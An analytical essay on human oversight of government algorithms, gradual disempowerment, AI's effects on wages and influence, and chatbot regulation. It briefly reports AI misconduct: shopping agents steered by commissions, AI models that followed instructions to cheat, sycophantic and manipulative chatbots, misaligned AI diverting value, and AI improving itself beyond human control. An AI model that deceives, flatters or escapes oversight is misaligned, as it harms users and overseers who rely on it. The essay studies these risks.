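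These experiments measure how acceptable people find decisions, which social scientists often call perceived legitimacy. In the philosophers' sense, legitimacy depends on who holds power and under what procedures, regardless of how people feel about it. A parent whose childcare benefit arrived on time in 2014 might have been content with the tax office without knowing that it was scoring her neighbour by nationality, but her contentment didn't justify the system. A taxpayer's resentment likewise doesn't make a lawful bill illegitimate if he has had every chance to challenge it.

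Acceptance still has practical value, because people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to comply with it. But if merely mentioning a human reviewer makes people accept an error-prone system, a government agency can win their approval without giving the reviewer enough time or information to correct errors.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies on human oversight, the requirement that a person review or approve what an automated system proposes. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume that people can judge when an algorithm is wrong, which reviewers struggle to do. In his view, the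 policies then make matters worse by making flawed systems seem respectable and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the official who reviews the decision.

Reviewing an accurate system's decisions is hard because a reviewer can introduce more mistakes than they correct. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 cases right. A diligent reviewer catches three of the five mistakes but wrongly overrules ten of the 95 correct results, leaving 12 mistakes. A colleague who approves everything leaves only the original five and finishes sooner. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day also has less than two and a half minutes for each.

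Experiments support part of Ben Green's argument. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Their own biases also influenced their decisions.

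But people don't follow algorithms blindly. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. In one experiment, ordinary citizens were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. Dutch civil servants tested shortly after the childcare scandal did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, which would be a small sign of institutional learning.

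The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores, and nobody told the workers. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova report that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

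These workers had information the algorithm lacked, since they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. In many experiments, reviewers have little information beyond what the algorithm is given. This suggests that an agency should judge oversight by what the reviewer knows and is free to do, and test it with planted errors before relying on it. Ben Green would go further by requiring agencies to show evidence that both the algorithm and the proposed oversight work, and to get public approval before using either.

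### What a person needs to contest a decision

An appeal gives the reviewer information that routine checking doesn't. Suppose that all five people with wrong results appeal, along with five who have no case. Half the cases the reviewer sees are mistakes, instead of one in 20, and each comes with the person's explanation of what the system missed. Even a reviewer who is poor at spotting errors in a long list may do well with these.

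Before people can appeal a decision, they need to be told that it was made and that software contributed to it. SyRI's targets could find out only if they thought to ask. People should also be told when they are under suspicion, even if they haven't yet been refused anything, because a fraud flag can affect how officials treat them for years.

They also need reasons specific enough to answer. A parent who has sent everything she has can't do much with "Your application is incomplete", but she can fix the problem in a day if the agency tells her that the contract for March lacks a signature. Lazar's publicity requirement covers the general rules behind such decisions, but a claimant also needs to know which rule the agency applied to her and on what evidence.

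Then somebody has to be able to reverse the decision. That person needs the whole file, the authority to overrule the software and protection from punishment for doing so. The Dutch officials who saw only a risk score could hardly have explained it, let alone corrected it. A reviewer whose agency depends on the money it reclaims will also find it hard to be fair.

The reviewer needs time to read the file, and the claimant needs time to find documents and get advice. If she has to repay €30,000 immediately, she may lose her home before she wins her appeal. If the government suspended collection until the appeal ended, it would lose some money from people who turn out to owe it, but much less than the Netherlands and Australia are now paying in compensation.

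Even this wouldn't have stopped Robodebt, because Carney's ruling corrected one debt and left the averaging rule in place. Agencies could be required to publish the reasons whenever a tribunal overturns an automated decision, and to check every other case for the same fault. Then the next person to receive a false debt wouldn't have to discover the error again.

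## Do people keep influence if AI does the work and the buying?

Appeals, well-trained reviewers and public explanations cost money, and a government has to want to pay for them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect governments to have much less reason to pay for them once AI can do people's jobs. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think states and companies look after people largely because they need them. For example, a technology company serves free meals because its engineers could leave.

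If AI did the work, such spending would no longer bring a return. Drago and Laine expect neglect to follow, and they call this the intelligence curse. They named it after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They think the intelligence curse would be stronger, because an oil state still needs people to run its wells and staff its army, and its rulers know that the oil will run out.

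People often object that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that parents may still want them, but nobody with money will have an incentive to fund the schools. Parents vote, as pensioners do, so this reply works only if votes stop mattering and parents have no money of their own. Critics of Drago and Laine mostly dispute the claim about money.

### Income without wages

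In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear, but argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could make so many copies that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running the machines. A government could also tax AI wages at more than half and give the money to people. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to AI owning property, since an investor can let her AI make as much money as possible unsupervised and still own the proceeds.

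He considers the resulting concentration of power a serious danger, but thinks everyone would lose power only if AI pursued goals its owners didn't share. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI disempowering everyone. He doubts that the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies would compete so hard that they all lost control.

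Kulveit made the main reply in the comments, arguing that people can't easily buy a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. He added that property rights last only as long as a state enforces them, so people who live on investments depend more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do today. Another commenter answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer, because the ability to work insures people against losing their property, and people who live on investments would not have that insurance.

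The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic's shares have since begun trading publicly, but investors who had to wait missed the company's earlier growth. Another participant replied that such barriers concentrate wealth among well-connected people but don't transfer it to AI, which supports Davidson's view.

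Another of the gradual disempowerment paper's authors responded to Davidson's doubt about leaders by suggesting that some might knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a century and then left everything to AI. Their rivals would feel pressure to do the same. This is possible but very speculative. Whether it happens makes little difference to people who own little, because they lose most of their income whether the gains go to a few people or to machines.

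### A worked example

A hypothetical economy produces 100 a year. Wages account for 60, spread evenly, and the other 40 goes to owners of capital. The bottom 90% of people own 10% of the capital, so they receive 54 in wages and 4 from capital, or 58 in total. The top 10% receive 42.

If wages fall to 5 and output stays the same, the bottom 90% receive 4.5 in wages and 9.5 from capital, a total of 14. If output also grows fivefold and wages remain a twentieth of it, they receive 70. That makes them about a fifth richer than at the start, but their share of output is a quarter of what it was. On average, someone in the top 10% used to receive about 6.5 times as much as someone in the bottom 90%, and now receives about 55 times as much.

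The example fits both accounts. People still receive all the income, as Davidson says, but nine people in ten have lost most of their economic weight, as Drago and Laine fear. Which description seems more important depends partly on whether relative disempowerment is bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a summary that Kulveit and colleagues posted online, argued that it needn't be, because the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and people don't generally regard that as bad. But the aristocracy was a small group that lost influence to a much larger one, whereas in the example nine-tenths of the population lose economic weight to the other tenth.

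### Wages when AI can do every job

The example assumes that wages collapse, which may not happen even if AI can do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every job but computing power is limited. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council since May 2025. In his model, it is worth employing a person because she frees computing power for other uses. In the long run, her wage is at most

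W = A × C,

where C is the computing power AI would need to do her work and A is what one more unit of computing power would produce.

Suppose a bookkeeper's job would take 10 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $5,000 a year in other work. The bookkeeper can then earn $50,000 a year. If every worker is like her and the economy has 10 units of computing power per worker, those units also produce $50,000 per worker, so wages are half of output. If computing power grows to 990 units per worker, output reaches $5 million per worker. The bookkeeper still earns $50,000, but wages are now 1% of output.

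Wages in the model therefore stop growing with the economy, and their share of income falls towards zero. But Restrepo shows that total wages stay at least as high as they were before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could, in principle, move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive market, their work in the AI economy must be worth at least that much, or the move would increase total output.

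If wages stayed at 60 in the worked example while output rose to 500, the bottom 90% would receive 98 instead of 70. They would be much better off than before, with about a fifth of all income. As output kept growing, their share of income would fall towards 10%, which is the share of capital they own.

This guarantee covers workers as a group, so individuals can still lose badly. If progress in software sets the pace of automation, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with that skill could do. The argument also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Barnett, whom Drago and Laine cite on this point, thinks wages could then fall below what people need to live. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would also help expand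 the supply of land and energy.

Many people might keep their current jobs. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, which doesn't. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere. As Fortune (2026) put it, much of what people do isn't important enough to bother replacing. Even so, a waiter's pay couldn't rise above the cost of automating the job.

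The model gives more reason for optimism about pay than about influence, because people could earn as much as they ever had and still gain almost nothing by going on strike. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped work today. In the bookkeeper's economy with 990 units of computing power per worker, output would fall by only 1% if everybody stopped.

### Jobs and pay so far

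Office hiring in the United States has slowed, but nothing like this collapse has happened. According to a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to companies hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

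Drago and Laine predicted that companies would begin this way, by hiring fewer junior staff, and only later dismiss more senior staff. In industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed across the whole economy. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also explain some of the missing jobs. The estimate of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020.

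Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who co-founded the worker-retraining nonprofit RAISE US, has warned that unemployment could destabilise American democracy. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that the nonprofit has more than $500 million to spend and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Companies that sell AI are therefore helping to pay for the response to its effects.

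In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They identified the occupations most exposed to AI from data on how people use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change. But the pandemic had disrupted pay in many low-wage jobs, so wages in these occupations might have diverged from the others even without AI.

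Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year or more, spread over 5.8 million workers. That is about a thousandth of American output. A loss of that size would reduce wages in the worked example from 60 to about 59.9, so it is weak evidence about whether they will ever fall to 5.

People may also remain in demand for some time. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Roughly 11 million workers might have to change occupations, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of jobs, so the people who most need new work would tend to have the least capital to live on.

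### What redistribution changes

In the version of the example where output reaches 500 and wages are 25, owners of capital receive 475. If the government takes half of that and divides it equally among everyone, the bottom 90% get about 214 from the government, 22.5 in wages and 24 from their own capital after tax. Their total is 260, or 52% of all income, compared with 58% before AI.

The tax restores most of their share, but over four-fifths of their income now comes from a payment that a later government could cut. This is the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. People could get the same 260 without an annual payment if the bottom 90% owned half of the capital instead of a tenth.

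*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the government tax AI and give everyone some of the money. People would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. Once they had built up enough capital, the government wouldn't need to redistribute income every year. A post on a University of Oxford blog goes further and proposes a world fund that would end mass absolute poverty, though not inequality. Restrepo raises the possibility of treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

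Wider share ownership would not necessarily give people a say in how companies are run. A person who owns a few shares through a fund has practically no influence over the companies in it. She could live comfortably on her dividends while a few managers decided what to build, which politicians to support and how much profit to pay out.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. According to Irwin and Brown, he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. These jobs would also depend on public money, but unlike people who live on dividends, carers could strike, and the people they look after would notice within hours.

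### What oil states suggest

A government that didn't need its people's labour might not choose any of these policies. The closest real cases are rentier states, and some have treated their people much better than others. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, both countries earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled for decades. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and the rate fell from 263 to 109.

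Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they have reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a state with powerful AI, because such a state could detect most threats early and armed drones might make an uprising hopeless. Their objection is plausible, but it depends on how AI affects policing, which we can't test using the history of oil.

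Researchers also disagree about whether oil money makes countries less democratic. Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies. But dictatorship could also be the cause of a country's dependence on oil, because a corrupt dictatorship may drive out every other industry.

To reduce this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2008) looked at how each country changed as its dependence on resources rose or fell. They found no evidence that oil and minerals undermined democracy or made transitions to it less complete. In the published version, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they argue that earlier studies covered too short a period and missed lasting differences between countries that had nothing to do with oil.

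Andersen and Ross reply that the long historical record hides a change in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of oil profits, much of which had previously gone to foreign companies. They argue that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after that change. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. A government that taxes the world's leading AI companies would be in a similar position to those oil states. A country that rents its AI from abroad might lose jobs without getting the windfall, so its government would still have to raise money from its own people.

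States that were democratic before their windfall seem to have done better. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest, capable civil service. Its national fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which would also have elections and courts in place before an AI windfall.

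But Norwegians still work, and oil provides only about 30% of their government's revenue, so the state needs their taxes and a strike can still shut down a port or a hospital. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well while it depends on its people, but not how it would treat them if it no longer needed their work.

Drago and Laine suggest tracking the sources of government revenue as an early warning of that situation. In 2022, corporate taxes averaged 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If corporate taxes rose towards that 75% share while income taxes shrank, a government would be losing its financial reason to invest in its citizens, even if it was still treating them well.

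### When AI does the buying

People also influence an economy through what they buy. Davidson relies on this when he argues that people with money will decide which AI-made films and articles succeed. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it also influences demand. AI agents could also weaken consumers' influence if people keep their money but no longer choose what to spend it on.

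The case for these agents is that searching is tedious and they can do much more of it than people. Imagine that shops sell the same washing machine at prices spread evenly between $500 and $700. A shopper with the patience to check three shops will find a best price of $550 on average, while an agent that checks 300 will find one of about $501. The agent saves her $49 and an afternoon of searching, and it can consider small shops she has never heard of. Shops that charge $650 would also lose customers who bought from them to avoid comparing prices.

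But if the company behind the agent takes commissions, the agent might pick a shop that charges $540. The shopper would still pay $10 less than she would have alone, so she would have no obvious reason to complain. The shop and the agent's company would share the other $39. Competition between agents would help if people could compare agents as easily as agents compare shops, but she would have to repeat the search to find out what her agent had missed.

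Researchers can test whose interests an AI shopping agent serves by giving it the same request many times and randomly changing which shop pays a commission. If its choices follow the commission, it is working at least partly for the company that collects the commission. Researchers could also change the order or wording of the listings, while keeping products and prices the same, to see whether presentation affects its choices.

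When both sides use AI agents, the better negotiator may take most of the gain. If a buyer would pay up to $420,000 for a house and the owner would accept $380,000, they have $40,000 to divide. Evenly matched agents might settle on $400,000. If the owner can afford a better model, the price might be $415,000, and the buyer would still be pleased to have paid less than her limit. An AI agent may also be more likely than a human broker to mislead the other side, since the AI models that Köbis and colleagues tested followed most instructions to cheat.

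Drago and Laine expect companies to trade more with one another and sell less to the public. Cafés would lose their customers as people lost their wages. Land, energy, computers and robots would keep their value because they help powerful people and institutions get what they want, such as military security or a colony on Mars. Eventually, much of the economy could "run in loops that avoid human consumers entirely".

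Davidson's point about ownership applies here too, because a company that sells only to other companies still has owners who can spend its profits. But those owners have influence only if they can direct how the money is used. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most convincing version of the opposing case is that people can compete only by using AI systems that divert over 99% of the value to the systems' own goals and leave people the rest. Davidson considers this coherent but unlikely.

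People could lose some of their influence as buyers even if AI is perfectly obedient. A woman whose agent chooses her groceries, renews her insurance and reinvests her dividends still owns everything she did before. If she can see and change the agent's criteria, and its purchases change accordingly, shops still have to respond to what she wants. But if the company that provides the agent sets the criteria for 100 million customers, a few of its employees may have more influence over what shops stock than the customers do.

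## Can institutions respond before dependence is hard to undo?

If one company's shopping agent serves 100 million people, a parliament can order the company to publish the agent's criteria or let customers change them. The order will achieve little if shops and shoppers can no longer manage without the agent. People who expect institutions to adapt therefore have to show that institutions will do so before shops and shoppers become that dependent.

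### Laws on AI companions

Legislators have acted fastest to protect children from chatbots. In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after discussing suicide with ChatGPT many times. State senators had introduced a chatbot bill, SB 243, three months earlier, and it gained attention after his death, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

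Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill named after Raine on 10 September 2026, after vetoing a stricter one in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the new law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, companies also become liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent excessive flattery and manipulative replies that isolate children from friends and family.

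The law will take time to change what companies do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the June version of the bill, which gave companies until July 2027 to comply. The attorney general had until January 2028 to issue rules for independent audits, and the audits would begin 180 days after the rules were issued. On that schedule, the first audits might not start until mid-2028, three years after Raine's death.

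That version also included a measure similar to Oberman's memory reset. Chatbots would delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot keep them. This may do little to reduce reliance, because the child would still remember the conversations.

On 28 October, during her re-election campaign, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The ban starts on 1 January 2027, and the state can seek damages or have a chatbot shut down. But several of the categories are vague, as a policy analyst told Levy, and a court may have to decide when a tutoring chatbot's praise becomes flattery. Companies must also check users' ages, so adults may have to prove their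 age too (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

China's rules go further and cover adults. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft, published in the last days of 2025, as a significant shift from controlling content towards preventing psychological harm. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies may not make users emotionally dependent, damage their real relationships or design a service to replace social contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members. If a user shows signs of dependence, the service must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

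The fines are small, at most about $30,000, but the authorities can also suspend a service. The same rules ban content that incites subversion or violates "socialist core values". The rules may therefore protect users from a company's influence while strengthening the state's.

China moved from draft to enforcement in under seven months, probably in part because five government agencies could issue the rules themselves. But the rules cover only services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua (2026), and leave out work assistants. The trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that such assistants can displace human contact too. None of these laws covers an adult who asks an assistant for recipes instead of phoning her sister, and it is hard to see how a law could.

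### Europe's delay

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before any of these laws, but has postponed the part most relevant here, its rules for "high-risk" systems. These systems include software that screens CVs, marks exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025), as well as systems that help decide who gets public benefits. The rules require companies to design them so that people can oversee them, understand their limits and override them.

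These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the European Union gave its final approval on 29 June. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the change became law on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

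The Council argued that the change would help European companies compete and give them more legal certainty. The technical standards that companies needed were also late, so keeping the original date might have caused confusion. Still, Europe's main safeguards for such systems will now apply more than nine years after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public in 2018.

The same amendment shows that the EU can act faster. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by making sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU responded with a ban on AI systems that do this, which took effect in December, less than a year later. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, also received its full enforcement powers on schedule in August, according to ComplexDiscovery. Politicians face less pressure to protect job applicants rejected by software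 because, unlike the victims of fake images, these applicants may never know what happened to them.

### The suits against OpenAI

American states have relied heavily on the courts while Congress has done little. In November 2025, lawyers for teenagers and adults filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). On 12 June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed the company for information about sycophancy and how it keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)).

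Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, 18 months after Raine's death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI says it has already built protections for children and will keep improving them.

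Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)), even though President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. But eight is far fewer than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta over children's safety. That litigation settled for $18 billion in August 2026, after about three years. Similar timing would put a settlement with OpenAI in 2029. It could come sooner, because courts have refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230, the law that long shielded social media companies from suits over users' posts (The Next Web (2026)).

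The threat of a judgment can change a company's behaviour before any judge rules. In August, two months after the subpoena, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. California's legislature was finishing its bill at about the same time, so it isn't clear whether the bill or the threat of a judgment influenced OpenAI more.

Meta's settlement also complicates the argument that competition defeats restraint. After agreeing to safety measures, Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI likewise says it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". A company that has to restrain itself therefore has a reason to support rules that restrain its rivals. This works better within one country than between countries, where no court can bind every competitor.

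### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed an international agreement to deal with a harm that has not yet happened. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that he wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. It has four aims:

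- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, the only part of the plan already in place. The technical basis for the first aim is weak. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

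The adaptation view would predict action this early, but the compact would cover only part of the problem. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI disobeying, so governments could fully meet the first aim and still not prevent it. The second and third aims would help more if developers also had to disclose how much work and decision-making their systems had taken over from people.

### Concern, votes and use

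Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all of them. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Another 37% chose a middle answer, so the size of the negative group depends partly on the options people are given.

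*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar results from a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

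Voters have had no easy way to act on this concern. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres became an issue in major midterm races, but a vote against a local data centre may be about electricity bills or noise. Concern has had a clearer effect on state laws about children. Adam's Law passed the California Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4.

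Negative views of AI haven't led people to use it less. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Americans were using AI more than ever when a Pew survey in June found their views of it overwhelmingly negative. Gallup found a similar pattern across countries, with more fear about the future in wealthy countries that have many daily users (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

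It may be consistent to find a chatbot useful and still fear what AI will do to society, much as a driver can worry about pollution. Someone who stops using the chatbot falls behind her colleagues, and the technology develops at the same pace. People in this position can't rely on their choices as customers to slow AI down, so they need laws, which depend on the political influence that AI may weaken.

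### What companies have changed

Companies can respond much faster than legislatures. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. No law required this, although families had already sued the company.

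Anthropic has tried to write similar concerns into a model's general aims. In January 2026 it published a new constitution that it uses to train Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to support people's independent thinking and to avoid encouraging reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, a programmer may just want working code, but if she has said she wants to learn, Claude should help her do that. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help her find support elsewhere.

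The constitution also covers the social structures that let people govern themselves. Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as some soldiers and officials would have done. This directly addresses the fear that the state will no longer need anyone who might disobey.

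An AI model's refusal is also a weaker safeguard than the refusal of human officials, which it would replace. Thousands of officials have to be persuaded or frightened separately, whereas copies of one model will probably all refuse or all comply. Anthropic can also rewrite Claude's constitution, and Lazar would ask who authorised the company to decide which uses of power are legitimate.

Companies often have a commercial incentive to let their AI flatter users, because flattery brings users back. The California committee cited a warning by Cheng and colleagues that this rewards companies for the harmful behaviour. OpenAI received the 42-state subpoena about a week after filing for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, and investors paying that much will want users to keep coming back.

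Companies also have an interest in shaping the law. Early in 2026 OpenAI and the child-safety group Common Sense Media proposed putting their own chatbot rules to California's voters. They dropped the plan after critics said the legislature should handle the matter, and OpenAI later supported Adam's Law. This may show that public pressure works, or that a large company can easily accept rules that cost its smaller rivals more, which was a start-up group's complaint about the bill.

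### Why going back is costly

A slow response matters more when people can't easily return to doing a task themselves, and returning gets harder over time. Staff who no longer practise a skill lose some of it, and the people who could have taught it retire. An agency that closes an office also loses that office's budget, building and informal knowledge of which rules cause trouble. To reopen it, the agency has to ask for new money for work that voters may think software does for free.

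Competition puts anyone who gives up AI at a disadvantage if their rivals keep using it. A bank that returned to human loan officers would have to charge more or approve loans more slowly than other banks. Users also grow attached to particular systems and may see their removal as a loss.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows that businesses can partly reverse a shift to AI. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It still used AI for most enquiries.

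OpenAI failed when it first tried to retire GPT-4o. It replaced the model with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Klarna had the advantage that many people still knew how to do customer service, newcomers could learn the job in weeks, and customers wanted the change. OpenAI could technically withdraw its model overnight, but the people it might have been protecting were the ones who objected, and they could take their money elsewhere. Its later success suggests that attachment can fade or shift, though some users may simply have become attached to the newer model.

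Neither company had to rebuild a profession. A benefits agency that dismissed its caseworkers ten years ago would face a much harder task, particularly if other agencies had done the same.

### Keeping the option open

Suppose an agency replaces 200 caseworkers with software and saves $14 million a year. It could keep 20 of them, at a cost of $1.4 million a year, to decide a randomly chosen tenth of the claims without the software's advice. If the software failed and each experienced caseworker could train three newcomers in a year, the agency would have 80 caseworkers after one year and could reach 200 during the second. An agency that had kept no caseworkers would first have to find people to train new ones.

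Keeping the staff would also allow regular comparison of human and software decisions. But the tenth of claimants whose cases went to staff would probably wait longer, and two people with identical claims might get different answers because they were randomly assigned to different decision-makers. A right of appeal would reduce that unfairness but not remove it.

The law can let claimants choose to have a person decide their case. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people the right, in many cases, to have a person review a decision that software made alone and that significantly affects them. If 5% of 100,000 claimants asked for a review and each review took an hour, the agency would need about three full-time reviewers. This would cost little and keep those reviewers practised at deciding cases. The cost would rise steeply if reviews were thorough or many more people asked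 for one, which gives an agency a reason to make the right hard to find.

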